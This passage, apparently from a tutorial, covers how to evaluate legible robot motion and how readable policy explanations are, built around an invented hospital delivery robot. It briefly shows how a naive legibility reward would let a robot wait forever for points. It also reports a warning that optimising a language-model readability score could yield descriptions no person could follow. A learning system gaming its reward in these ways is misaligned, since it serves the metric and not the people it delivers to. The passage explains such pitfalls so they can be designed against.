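3. Ask them to stop the video as soon as they know where the robot is going, name the goal and rate their confidence.
4. Include "somewhere else" among the answers.
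5. Show another group only the part before a visitor would have to choose, and ask the same questions.

The last step is necessary because people who choose when to answer can skip the confusing part, as they did with the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa slowed the videos in that experiment to 28 seconds so that reaction times would matter less. Slowing the videos is sensible for comparing paths, but it gives people far more time to think than a visitor has, so the hospital should repeat the test at normal speed.

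A score that combines time and correctness can rate an early wrong answer almost as highly as a late correct one. Suppose a 10-second video shows a robot heading for the left door, and a correct answer scores one point for each second remaining. Someone who names the left door after 9 seconds scores 1, and someone who names the right door after 2 seconds scores 0. The scores are nearly equal, but in the corridor the second person would have stepped into the robot's path while the first was still waiting. The evaluator should therefore report early wrong answers separately, especially confident ones. Plotting the share of people who are correct at each moment also shows more than a single average.

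In *Human-Robot Interaction Video Sequencing Task (HRIVST) for Robot's Behaviour Legibility*, Rossi, Coppola and colleagues offer a ready-made test, which they validated on 86 participants. They cut 12 videos of robots into three to six clips each. Participants put the clips in order, then said what the robot intended and what it would do next. They could score up to 6 points for the order and 1 for each correct answer, for a maximum of 8 per video.

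The test was internally consistent (Cronbach's α = 0.97). Scores correlated moderately with an established picture test of how well people infer what others are thinking (r = 0.33) but not with tests of general cognitive function or abstract reasoning. Average scores were lowest for a robot bringing a tool to a worker (4.7) and highest for a humanoid tidying up a paper figure (7.9).

The test doesn't address the visitor's question, because participants see all the clips, as often as they like, before they answer. Their scores therefore can't show how early the goal became clear. Participants can also use common sense to help order the clips, since a bottle has to be open before anyone can pour from it. The test would suit a robot with a long household task better than one choosing between two doors.

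Videos with explanatory keywords scored lower than videos without them (p = .02). The keywords may not have caused the difference, because the two sets showed different robots doing different tasks. Rossi and colleagues also note that poor camera angles may have lowered some scores.

### Adding legibility to the reward

The delivery robot's policy sets only its speed, and a route planner chooses the path. Suppose the engineer trains a new policy that also steers. Nothing in the reward makes it choose the wide path, so she has to add something that does.

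An obvious idea is to pay the robot at every step for the probability that an observer would give to the true goal:

new reward = old reward + λ × P(true goal | motion so far)

This can go badly wrong. With λ set to 4, a robot that waits for one step outside the correct door, where the probability is 0.95, earns 4 × 0.95 − 1 = 2.8. It can still deliver on the next step, which is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 after discounting. The total of 20.8 is more than the 20 it would get for delivering at once, so it never goes in. Charging for ambiguity avoids this:

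new reward = old reward − λ × (1 − P(true goal | motion so far))

The robot now always incurs a penalty for waiting. Over the four moments in the example, the penalties add up to 1.5λ on the direct path and 1.0λ on the wide one. If the wide path takes one extra step, which adds a penalty of 1, then ignoring discounting, the robot will take the wide path when λ is above about 2.

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, trained simulated agents with a legibility reward. This reward was the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal after seeing only the current state and action. Each team paired a leader that knew the order of the tasks with a follower that had to infer it from the leader's behaviour. The study compared legible leaders with leaders trained only to do the task well.

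In a foraging game where two agents had to meet at each item of food, the followers of legible leaders identified the next item about half a step to one step sooner on small grids and roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner on large ones. Teams with legible leaders finished significantly faster on five of seven grid sizes and about equally fast on the other two. The followers spent less time going the wrong way, which made up for any time the leaders lost by moving legibly.

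In a pursuit game, legible leaders helped the team catch seven fleeing prey in about 90 steps instead of 113 on the smallest grid, but made no significant difference on the two larger grids. Faria and colleagues suggest that the leaders' detours gave the prey more time to group together.

The followers in both games were programs that inferred goals by Bayes' rule. A visitor might conclude that the leader was broken, but these programs could not, so the gains are probably closer to a best case.

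### Changing the policy after training

A reward term has a practical drawback. If the hospital adds a third door, the engineer has to train the policy again. Persiani and Hellström, in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, instead adjust the Q-values of a policy that has already learned its task:

new Q-value = old Q-value + α × log P(true policy | state, action)

The probability comes from an observer model that compares candidate policies, here one for each door. An action equally likely under both policies gives a probability of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.69α, while an action that only the true policy would take has no penalty.

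Suppose the robot is going to the left door. Driving straight on has a Q-value of 14.3, and bearing left has 13.6. Driving straight on is equally likely for either door, so the probability that the robot is going left is 0.5 if it does this. Bearing left is three times as likely if the robot is going left, which raises that probability to 0.75. With α = 1, the new values are 13.6 for driving straight on and 13.3 for bearing left, so the robot drives straight on. With α = 2, they are 12.9 and 13.0, so it bears left.

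Persiani and Hellström tested the method in a simulated tunnel with patches of four colours. The agent earned a reward for moving over its own colour and failed if it hit an obstacle. The observer model had to work out which colour it was after. These are some of their results, over 200 runs for each value of α:

| α | Average probability of the true policy | Share of available reward | Runs without a collision |
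|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 87% |

With four colours, an observer who learned nothing from the motion would give the true policy a probability of 0.25, so the original agent was barely legible. The adjustment made it much more legible and reduced its reward only slightly. Persiani and Hellström conclude that noticeable losses occur only when α is high, but even the smallest value raised the collision rate from about 1 per cent to 5 per cent, which matters for a robot that shares a corridor with patients.

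With α = 5 and two doors, a completely unambiguous action gains up to 3.5 points over an ambiguous one. In the example with the nurse, slowing scores only 3.0 points higher than continuing, so a large α could make the robot continue instead. The engineer should therefore apply the adjustment only to actions that have already passed a safety check. The study had no human participants, and its observer model used the agent's own Q-values, which visitors don't have.

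### Recent work on learned legible motion

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 uses diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a path by imitating demonstrations, not from a reward. Earlier methods mostly produced a single, maximally legible path. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) added a setting that ranges from deliberately ambiguous to highly legible. At the highest setting, the paths were about as legible as those of Legibility Diffuser, an earlier method, and the legibility score changed smoothly as the setting was adjusted. The observer model uses only the robot's position, not its speed, so it couldn't score the delivery robot's habit of slowing before a door.

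Jacquet Crétides and colleagues let the scene determine the setting. Their robot exaggerates only when another goal lies close enough to its route to cause confusion, and otherwise takes the efficient path. These are their results for a wheeled robot with two possible goals, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values in the training data:

| Method | Distance from wrong goal, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, clear scenes |
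|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.85 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| Adaptive method | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.85 |

Legibility Diffuser stayed furthest from the wrong goal but took extremely inefficient paths, even when its goal was clear. The adaptive method came somewhat closer to the wrong goal in ambiguous scenes but took the most efficient paths in clear ones. Its behaviour seems right for a hospital, where the robot needs to exaggerate its motion near the two doors but not along the rest of the corridor.

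However, distance from the wrong goal is a poor measure of legibility. A robot that drove away from both doors would score well, although a visitor could not tell where it was going. Neither team tested its paths on people, and both name this as the next step. The newest methods therefore have less evidence from human observers than Dragan and Srinivasa's had more than ten years earlier.

Other researchers have changed what the motion should reveal, and to whom. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot control the motion together, and the robot moves to show its estimate of the person's goal and how certain that estimate is. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) covers several observers, and motion that hides a goal as well as motion that reveals it. The delivery robot also has several observers, and a swing that is obvious to a visitor beside the doors may be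 invisible to a patient who sees the robot head-on.

### When to state the goal in words

A robot can also announce where it is going. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes two options for a robot, which can conform to people's expectations or change them by communicating. A "Left ward" sign on the front of the delivery robot is an example of the second. The sign is easy to keep accurate because the destination is one of the eight readings in the robot's state, and the sign can copy it directly.

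Words are better when legible motion would be unsafe or impossible. In a narrow corridor, the robot has no room to swing wide. With three doors, no swing can single out the middle one. Dragan and Srinivasa found that their algorithm would make the goal clearer by steering closer to an obstacle than people expect, which is unacceptable if the obstacle is a patient. Words also help when visitors don't know the possible goals, since a sign can name a cupboard they wouldn't have thought of.

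Motion is still necessary when people can't learn the robot's goal from words. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues consider it most important for simple robots that lack speech or gaze. In the hospital, a visitor may not read the language on the sign or may see the robot from the side, and spoken announcements would wake patients at night. A sign that names the ward also doesn't help someone who doesn't know which door leads to it, so an arrow may work better.

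The hospital can test both paths with and without the sign. If visitors who have the sign choose the right door just as early when the robot takes the direct path as when it takes the wide one, the robot should drive straight, and the medicines will arrive sooner. If the wide path still helps people who can't read the sign, the hospital could keep it for the last few metres, where the two doors are easiest to confuse.

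## Measuring how easily the explanation can be read

A visitor can read a sign that says "Left ward" almost without effort. A one-page decision tree takes much longer to read, and the nurse who needs it has only ten seconds. An evaluator can estimate reading effort from the explanation's form, such as the number of branches in a tree or the length of the words in a sentence, or by recording how long people take to use the explanation and what mistakes they make. Measures of form don't require any readers, so an engineer can calculate them for a thousand explanations overnight. They are useful only if they predict how people will read the explanation, and some predict this poorly.

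### The size and shape of a tree

These are the usual measures of form for trees and rules:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Depth | Number of conditions on the longest path from the top of the tree to an action |
| Leaves | Endpoints of the tree, each of which gives an action |
| Rules | Separate "if … then …" statements; a tree has one for each leaf |
| Features | Different readings that the explanation mentions |
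| Conditions per path | Number of conditions a reader checks to reach one action |

The number of leaves determines a tree's total size but not its shape. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a tree with K leaves has 2K − 1 nodes and a depth of at most K − 1. A tree with eight leaves therefore has 15 nodes, but its depth can range from three to seven.

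Suppose the engineer has two such trees for the invented delivery robot. One is balanced, so every path has three conditions. The other is lopsided, and its first condition is whether the nearest person is more than six metres away. If so, the robot continues. This condition is true in 900 of the 1,000 logged states. The other 100 are spread evenly over the remaining seven leaves, which are two to seven conditions deep.

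| | Balanced tree | Lopsided tree |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 8 | 8 |
| Depth | 3 | 7 |
| Average conditions per path, all states | 3 | 1.4 |
| Average conditions per path, person within six metres | 3 | 4.9 |

The lopsided tree is quicker to use for most of the day but slower when someone is close to the robot, which is when the ward operator needs it. The evaluator should therefore report the number of conditions separately for critical states.

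*Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a suggested limit of five to nine conditions on what people can understand, and reports that trees with up to 20 levels gave explanations that far exceeded it. The limit is a rough guide, because a nurse with the tree in front of her can check one condition at a time but would struggle to remember seven of them without it.

A tree can also be too small to be informative. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two trees that classify mushrooms, with average path lengths of 1 and 6.1. The shorter tree tests only whether the mushroom has no odour, and the paper concludes that a short path does not necessarily make a tree more comprehensible. It seems clearer to say that the short tree is very easy to read but gives the reader little information.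 The surrogate that always predicts "continue" is an extreme case because it has no conditions.

The conditions can also differ in difficulty. Many of the trees in Kohler and colleagues' 2024 study test the difference between two features, such as a player's present position minus its previous one. They argue that people can still understand these conditions because the differences represent distances. That is true of two positions, but their method considers every pair of features, and the delivery robot's battery charge minus a nurse's heading would be meaningless.

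### Counting operations

Counting the steps needed to work out an action lets researchers compare a tree with other kinds of model. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted the operations a computer performs for one input in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. Each branch of a tree takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended, and making the comparison. In their example, the same tree needs 17 operations for an input that ends five levels down and 32 for one that ends ten levels down.

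They then tested the count on 1,000 people, of whom 930 passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried properly. Each participant worked out the output of three models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a very small neural network. Participants then said what the output would be if one input changed slightly. A guess had a 50% chance of being right on each question.

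| Model | Correct for the original input | Correct after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1% | 77.3% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression | 63.7% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% |

People took longer as the number of operations rose. Their accuracy clearly fell with the count only for decision trees, although the paper's abstract reports the decline without that restriction. The count is therefore a reasonable guide to reading time, but a guide to mistakes mainly when comparing decision trees. The study also confirms that people can't usefully read a neural network's calculations. Some participants spent over 30 minutes on a network with three hidden units, and the small network that could run the delivery robot has 128.

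### Measuring programs without readers

A tree can also be written as a program of "if" and "else" statements. The program's run time is easier to measure than its number of operations, and Kohler and colleagues used it in 2024 as a stand-in for readability. Their programs took 79 microseconds per decision on average. Trees with the same number of tests took 236 microseconds in a standard software library, and neural networks took 466. The programs were converted from the trees, so the threefold difference between programs and trees comes from the software, not from anything a reader has to work through.

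Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, corrected this by "unfolding" every policy, which means rewriting it in plain Python with all its arithmetic spelled out in order. They ran the programs on the same type of processor. Running time represents the effort of working out one action, and the program's size in bytes represents the effort of reading all of it. The two can differ greatly for a tree, because a reader who wants one action follows only one path.

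The measurements covered about 40,000 policies for simple control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. In a check on the control tasks, policies of the same type had nearly the same running time before unfolding, regardless of how many parameters they had. After unfolding, trees ran faster than neural networks. This agrees with earlier user studies, where people found trees easier to understand. When judged by size, however, a network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The number of readings in the state was by far the best predictor of running time.

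No one read any of these programs. The agreement with earlier user studies concerns broad types of model, so it doesn't show that a program 10 per cent smaller than another is any easier to read. A program with fewer bytes can even be harder to read. In an unfolded program, the distance to the nearest person might appear as "s[1]", which takes 4 bytes. Replacing it with "distance_to_person", which takes 18, makes the program larger but much easier to read.

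### Asking a language model to rebuild the program

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, replaced the human reader with a language model. Their LINT score is based on the idea that if a program is readable, someone can describe it well enough for another person to rebuild it:

1. One copy of the model reads the program and describes it in ordinary language, without programming jargon or line-by-line instructions.
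2. Another copy checks the description for jargon, and asks for a new one if it finds any.
3. A third copy writes a program from the description alone. It makes five attempts, and the best one counts.
4. The evaluator compares the behaviour of the original and rebuilt programs.

The score for a set of *n* programs is

LINT = (1/n) Σ B(original program, rebuilt program)

where B is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1, such as the share of states in which both programs choose the same action.

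Bashir and colleagues tested the score on programs that they or others had deliberately made hard to read. For ten standard programming problems, GPT-4 rebuilt every clear program perfectly and none of the scrambled ones, which had won prizes in a contest for unreadable code. They also took 20 computer-written policies for a strategy game and added lines that had no effect on the play:

| Program that GPT-4 described | Same actions | Same match results |
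|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| With 10 useless lines | 86.6% | 70.5% |
| With 23 useless lines | 73.2% | 49.0% |
| Baseline: a different policy from the same set | 73.3% | 61.5% |

The score falls as the programs become more cluttered, as it should. A score of 73 per cent is only the baseline, because a policy chosen at random from the same set matches the original just as often. For the delivery robot, a rebuilt program that always continued would match 90 per cent of actions, so the engineer should use balanced agreement for B.

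The score measures how readable a program is to a particular language model. Bashir and colleagues point out that the model may have more knowledge of strategy games than the people meant to learn from the program. A newer model than GPT-4 could probably rebuild some of the scrambled programs, which would raise their scores without making them any easier for people to read. Bashir and colleagues also warn against training a system to maximise the score, because it might learn to convey the program in descriptions that no person could follow.

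A language model may also give the right answer without relying on the explanation, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines. Bashir and colleagues checked for this by asking GPT-4 to write a good policy for the same game map without any description. The best of five attempts reproduced only 42 per cent of match results, so the descriptions mattered. An engineer should run the same check for the delivery robot.

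### Reading ease of text

For sentences, the best-known measure of form is the Flesch reading ease formula, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Higher scores mean easier text. Suppose the delivery robot stops beside a parked bed, and the engineer has two explanations:

- "The robot stopped because the gap beside the bed was too narrow."
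- "The policy selected termination of forward motion because the lateral clearance adjacent to the stationary bed was below the minimum value that it needs in order to continue."

The short explanation has 12 words and 16 syllables, so its score is 206.835 − 12.18 − 112.8, or about 82. The long one has 28 words and 53 syllables, so its score is 206.835 − 28.42 − 160.14, or about 18. Three-quarters of the difference comes from the longer words and the rest from the longer sentence. Splitting the long explanation into two equal sentences would raise its score to about 32, while using words as short on average as those in the short one would raise it to about 66.

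The formula counts only words, sentences and syllables. "The robot stopped because a nurse was less than two metres away" also has 12 words and 16 syllables, so it also scores 82, even though it is false, because the robot stopped for the gap. The nonsensical sentence "The bed stopped because the robot beside the gap was too narrow" gets the same score.

Short words can also be unfamiliar. "The robot stopped because its Q for go was less than Q for stop" scores 96, the highest of all, but would mean nothing to a nurse who has never heard of a Q-value. The evaluator can find such words by asking a few nurses to underline any word they couldn't explain to a colleague.

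Scores for single sentences are also unstable, because one extra syllable in a 12-word sentence lowers the score by seven points. It is better to score a few hundred of the robot's messages together and use the result to find clumsy wording rather than to decide whether nurses understand the messages.

### Testing people's reading

A reading test gives a person the explanation and a state and asks which action follows. For the ward operator, the evaluator could run it like this:

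1. Show the nurse the explanation and describe a situation in the same terms, for example a person three metres ahead and a gap of 0.9 metres.
2. Ask what the robot will do according to the explanation, even if she thinks the explanation is wrong.
3. Record her answer and how long she took, and let her say that she can't tell.
4. Change one reading and ask whether the action would change.
5. Mark her answers against the explanation, not against the robot's policy.

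*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) used similar instructions to compare trees and rules. It told participants that the answers depended only on the structure of the model, and asked them to choose "Skip" if they had no answer after about two minutes. A skip option separates people who gave up from people who misread. For the ward operator, the limit should be ten seconds.

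This test measures how well a nurse can read the explanation, which stays in view and contains everything she needs to answer. She could answer every question correctly and forget the tree as soon as she puts it down. Only a test on behaviour she has not seen would show whether she can predict what the robot will do.

People can pass a reading test without knowing what the explanation is about. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) gives a worked example in which a tree for Ms. Pac-Man tests whether "Feature 12" is at most 14173.283, then tests features 4 and 2, and leads to action 7. Anyone who can compare two numbers can follow it, but the features have no names, so the reader learns nothing about ghosts or dots. The questions in Qian and colleagues' later study give values for the same three features, so they were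 probably written for this tree. Good results in a reading test therefore show only that people can follow the explanation, although slow answers or mistakes are strong evidence against it.

### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used reading tests to find out which kinds of complexity matter most. They wrote sets of rules that supposedly came from a machine learning system and recommended food or medicine to aliens, so that no one could answer from prior knowledge. Participants worked out a recommendation, checked one, or said whether changing one observation would change whether a recommendation was right. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long over any answer.

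These are the estimated effects on the time people took to answer correctly:

| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more newly defined concept | +5.9 seconds | +6.0 seconds |
| One more line | +1.0 second | +1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each line's output | +1.6 seconds | +2.4 seconds |
| One more repetition of the input terms | +0.9 seconds | +1.9 seconds |
| Concepts written out where they occur instead of defined by name | −7.9 seconds | −13.0 seconds |

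New concepts and writing them out had significant effects for both food and medicine, while repetition had no significant effect for either. Length had a significant effect for only one of the two, which was food according to the paper's text but medicine according to the p-values in its table.

A newly defined concept took readers about as much time as five or six extra lines. In the hospital, an engineer might shorten the rules by defining a "conflict zone" as any place where a person is within two metres of the robot and walking towards it. Learning that term could take more than half of the ward operator's ten seconds. On this evidence, the engineer should write out the two conditions wherever they apply, even though this makes the rules longer.

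That advice is safest for people who rarely see the explanation. Each question in the study was about a different alien, so participants had little chance to get used to a definition. A nurse who sees "conflict zone" on the screen every day will soon learn what it means, and the shorter rule may then be faster.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer when the task was harder. They had also excluded most of the people who struggled during practice. Under a fixed time limit, the same difficulty would probably cause mistakes, so the hospital needs to record both time and accuracy. People were significantly less accurate on questions about a changed observation than on questions that asked them to work out a recommendation. Nurses may therefore be able to answer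 "what will it do?" but not "what would it do if she stepped back?"

### One driving policy in four formats

Researchers often compare explanations that differ in content as well as presentation, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helped. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, kept the content the same. They started with a policy for a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The policy was itself a decision tree with a depth of three, so an explanation could describe it exactly. They presented it in four formats:

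- the decision tree as a diagram
- basic text, which a template generated from the tree
- modified text, with simpler wording and indentation
- a program made of "if" and "else" statements

Each of the 231 participants, recruited online, saw one format. They first watched one of two one-minute videos, which ended with the car either reaching a finish line or crashing. The car followed the same policy in both. Participants then watched four eight-second clips, chose what the car would do next from five options, and rated their confidence. They repeated the task with the explanation, then filled in a questionnaire about usefulness, ease of use, attitude, trust and whether they would want to use it.

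The main score combines correctness with confidence:

score = Σ (confidence after × correctness after) − Σ (confidence before × correctness before)

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence ranges from 0.2 to 1. Someone who answers wrongly with confidence 0.6 before reading the explanation and correctly with confidence 0.8 afterwards gains 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 points on that question.

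People did best with the tree, answering about 1.1 more of the four questions correctly than people with the basic text and 1.3 more than people with the modified text. On the combined score, the tree was 2.5 points ahead of the modified text, and the program was 1.4 points ahead of it. The modified text had simpler wording, which would normally raise its reading ease score, but people predicted no better with it than with the basic text. A diagram probably helps because readers can follow one branch and ignore the rest, while in a paragraph they first have to find the relevant sentence.

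The questionnaire gave a different ranking. People rated the modified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program, although they predicted worst with it. They found the program harder to use than any other format. Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that people preferred text to trees in general, but the only significant disadvantage they report for the tree is that people rated it less useful than the modified text. Trust did not differ significantly between formats.

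As people's experience of computer science increased, the modified text did worse on the combined score relative to the tree and the program, and the preference for text over programs weakened. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task. Only 46 people reported any such experience, and they rated it themselves, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction fits the hospital's audiences, since an engineer may read a program comfortably but a nurse probably won't.

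Watching the car crash had less effect than the paper's abstract suggests. People who had seen the crash had a worse attitude to the explained car. For example, they agreed less that using it would be pleasant. The crash had no significant effect on how useful or easy to use they found the car, or on how well they predicted its behaviour. It may have reduced trust, but the data did not meet the assumptions of the test used to detect this. If the delivery robot has just hit someone, nurses may rate its explanations less favourably without being any worse at reading them. The hospital should therefore record who knew about the accident before it compares their ratings.

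## Choosing an explanation when the criteria conflict

An explanation rarely does best on every criterion. A tree short enough for a nurse to read leaves out cases an engineer needs. People may prefer the explanation that helps them least, or feel they understand a robot they can't predict. A path that reveals the robot's goal may not be the one people expect. The hospital therefore needs a way to choose, but it should first know which conflicts are real, because the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

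### What a smaller tree loses

Removing a leaf from a decision tree makes it quicker to read but merges situations in which the policy may act differently. How much this matters depends on whether the tree has to replace the policy or describe it.

In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) calculated how well a small tree can do as a replacement. Their method, OMDT, needs a complete model of the task, including the probability of every outcome, and searches for the tree of a given size with the highest return. They tried it on 13 small problems, allowing each tree seven conditions and eight leaves, and in eight of them the trees came close to the best possible return. One problem was to steer a robot through a block of 125 cells, any of which might make it disappear. A tree with seven conditions achieved the same return on this problem as a tree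 with 68 that copied the best policy exactly.

VIPER, which imitates a policy instead of maximising return directly, did worse than OMDT on eight problems, equally well on three and better on two. The gap was wide on a 12 × 12 grid of slippery ice with holes, where VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and OMDT's scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 for random actions to 1 for the best policy. The policy that VIPER imitated often crossed the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its tree's few leaves there. The tree itself never reached that side, and it had too few other leaves to avoid the holes on the left.

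Vos and Verwer call this wasted capacity, which is true if the tree is in control. If the tree is there to explain the original policy, the leaves describing the right-hand side are useful, because that policy goes there. OMDT's tree is a different policy that earns a good return, so an engineer who read it to learn about her robot's network would be misled. The problems were also tiny, with at most 2,424 states, while the delivery robot has billions.

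*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion* (Acero and Li, 2024) measured the loss of fidelity more directly. Acero and Li trained neural networks to make a simulated four-legged robot walk, trot, pace and bound, then fitted three simpler kinds of model to each network. The first adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, the second adds up a curve for each sensor reading and for some pairs of readings, and the third is a single formula. They scored each model by R², the share of the variation in the network's commands that the model reproduces.

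The two kinds of sum reached 0.95 to 0.99 and kept the robot moving steadily. The sums of trees earned more reward than the networks, by over 10 per cent for walking and by 2 to 7 per cent for the other three gaits. The formulas were the most compact of the three, but they reached only 0.66 to 0.73, and the robot managed no more than a couple of strides with them. An engineer can inspect the more accurate models one curve at a time, but each of the robot's 12 joints has its own set of curves, so she would struggle to understand them all together.

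The loss doesn't always grow steadily as a tree shrinks. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, turned networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then cut branches that the trees seldom used. These are some of their results for a simulated moon lander:

| Leaves | Average return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
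| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 117 | 149.0 | 56.6% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves had a higher return than the one with 126. Returns varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 90 to 160, so the smaller differences may mean little. Still, an engineer who tried only the tree with 117 leaves would conclude that small trees don't work for this task, so she should test a range of sizes. She should also count matching actions at each size, because return doesn't measure fidelity.

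Counting rules can make an explanation look simpler than it is. In the submarine game Seaquest, an earlier readable policy had 16 rules and needed 23.56 checks per decision on average. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) presents a policy with two to four rules that needs at most three checks. But each rule only selects a skill, such as a way of moving or fighting, and a neural network carries out the skill. The paper acknowledges that its count covers only the top layer. A delivery robot with the single rule "if a person is near, use the careful network; otherwise use the fast one" would score even better, but nobody could tell from that rule whether the robot stops.

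### Full detail and the people who need less

Accuracy can also conflict with the needs of the audience. Phillips and colleagues observe that a detailed explanation may accurately reflect a system's processing but be less useful and accessible to some people, while a brief one may be easy to understand but describe the system incompletely. They compare this to a neuroscientist who describes a new finding in full to a colleague, in outline to a student and differently again to her parents.

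The comparison is plausible, and some experiments support it. *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rosenfeld, 2021) cites a study of 3,800 people in which more detailed explanations hurt performance. In Paleja and colleagues' Minecraft experiment, novices built faster with a short phrase than with an accurate decision tree.

However, leaving something out is different from saying something false. An explanation can omit a detail if it wouldn't change the reader's decision. For example, "The robot stops at narrow gaps" omits what the robot does near the ward door, but a nurse watching a parked bed doesn't need to know that. "The robot always stops for people" is just as short, but it is false and could get a patient hurt. The hospital can also avoid much of this conflict by giving the engineer and the nurse different versions.

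### Whether readable policies perform worse

The hospital could control the robot with a readable policy, which would serve as its own explanation. That explanation would be perfectly accurate, but the robot might do its job less well.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features. In her project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results let her team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. She also criticises a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows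 accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises, because its axes have no units and it is not based on data.

Others assume a trade-off. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) quotes Caruana and colleagues, writing about healthcare, as saying that "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility". According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Whether it arises therefore depends on the task and on how accurate and how readable the model has to be.

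Dziugaite and colleagues explain how both sides can be right. They divide a classifier's error into approximation error, which is the error of the best model of the permitted kind, and estimation error, which is the extra error from having limited data to find that model. Restricting the choice to readable models can't reduce the approximation error, but it may reduce the estimation error.

Suppose the best complex model is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and limited data add 6 points, for a total of 8 per cent. The best readable model is wrong in 4 per cent of cases, but limited data add only 1 point because there are fewer readable models to choose from. Its total is 5 per cent, so it is more accurate than the complex model. If ten times as much data cut the complex model's extra error to 1 point, its total would fall to 3 per cent and it would be the more accurate one. A simulator can give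 a robot a great deal of experience, which probably weakens this argument for readable policies.

All of Rudin's own examples concern predictions, such as medical risks or reoffending, and a robot has to act. The results for control tasks are mixed. Ringer and Tokic compared networks with the large trees they extracted before pruning:

| Simulated task | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
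| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Moon lander, fixed thrusts | 149 | 233 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Two-legged walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree beat the network on the moon lander, perhaps because the network had overfitted, as Ringer and Tokic suggest. On the two running and walking robots, it lost over 40 per cent and over 50 per cent of the return. A tree with 1,024 leaves is too large for anyone to read, and a smaller one would probably have lost more.

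Whether the half-cheetah's tree failed depends on the threshold for success. In their 2025 study, Kohler and colleagues counted this task as solved at a return of 3,000, which the tree easily exceeds. By their standards, some fairly readable programs solved the half-cheetah and Pong, but none solved Seaquest, whose state contains 180 numbers. On the moon lander, making a policy more readable did not reduce its performance, up to a point. The type of model that best balanced readability and performance varied by task, with a small neural network best for the lander and a tree best for Pong.

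Better training may narrow the gap. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents SYMPOL, which trains a tree directly instead of converting a network into one, so nothing is lost in conversion. SYMPOL was consistently among the best-performing readable methods on control tasks. Its trees averaged 50.5 nodes, or about 26 leaves. A rival method's trees averaged 16.5 nodes but performed very poorly.

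Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) proved in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that a small decision tree can represent an optimal policy for a maze with *k* obstacles in *d* dimensions. The tree's required depth grows no faster than log *k* + 2^*d*, so doubling the obstacles in a two-dimensional maze adds only a fixed number of levels. Each condition tests a weighted sum of coordinates, though, which is harder to read than "is the gap under one metre?" Kohler and colleagues object that a policy isn't interpretable just because it is a tree.

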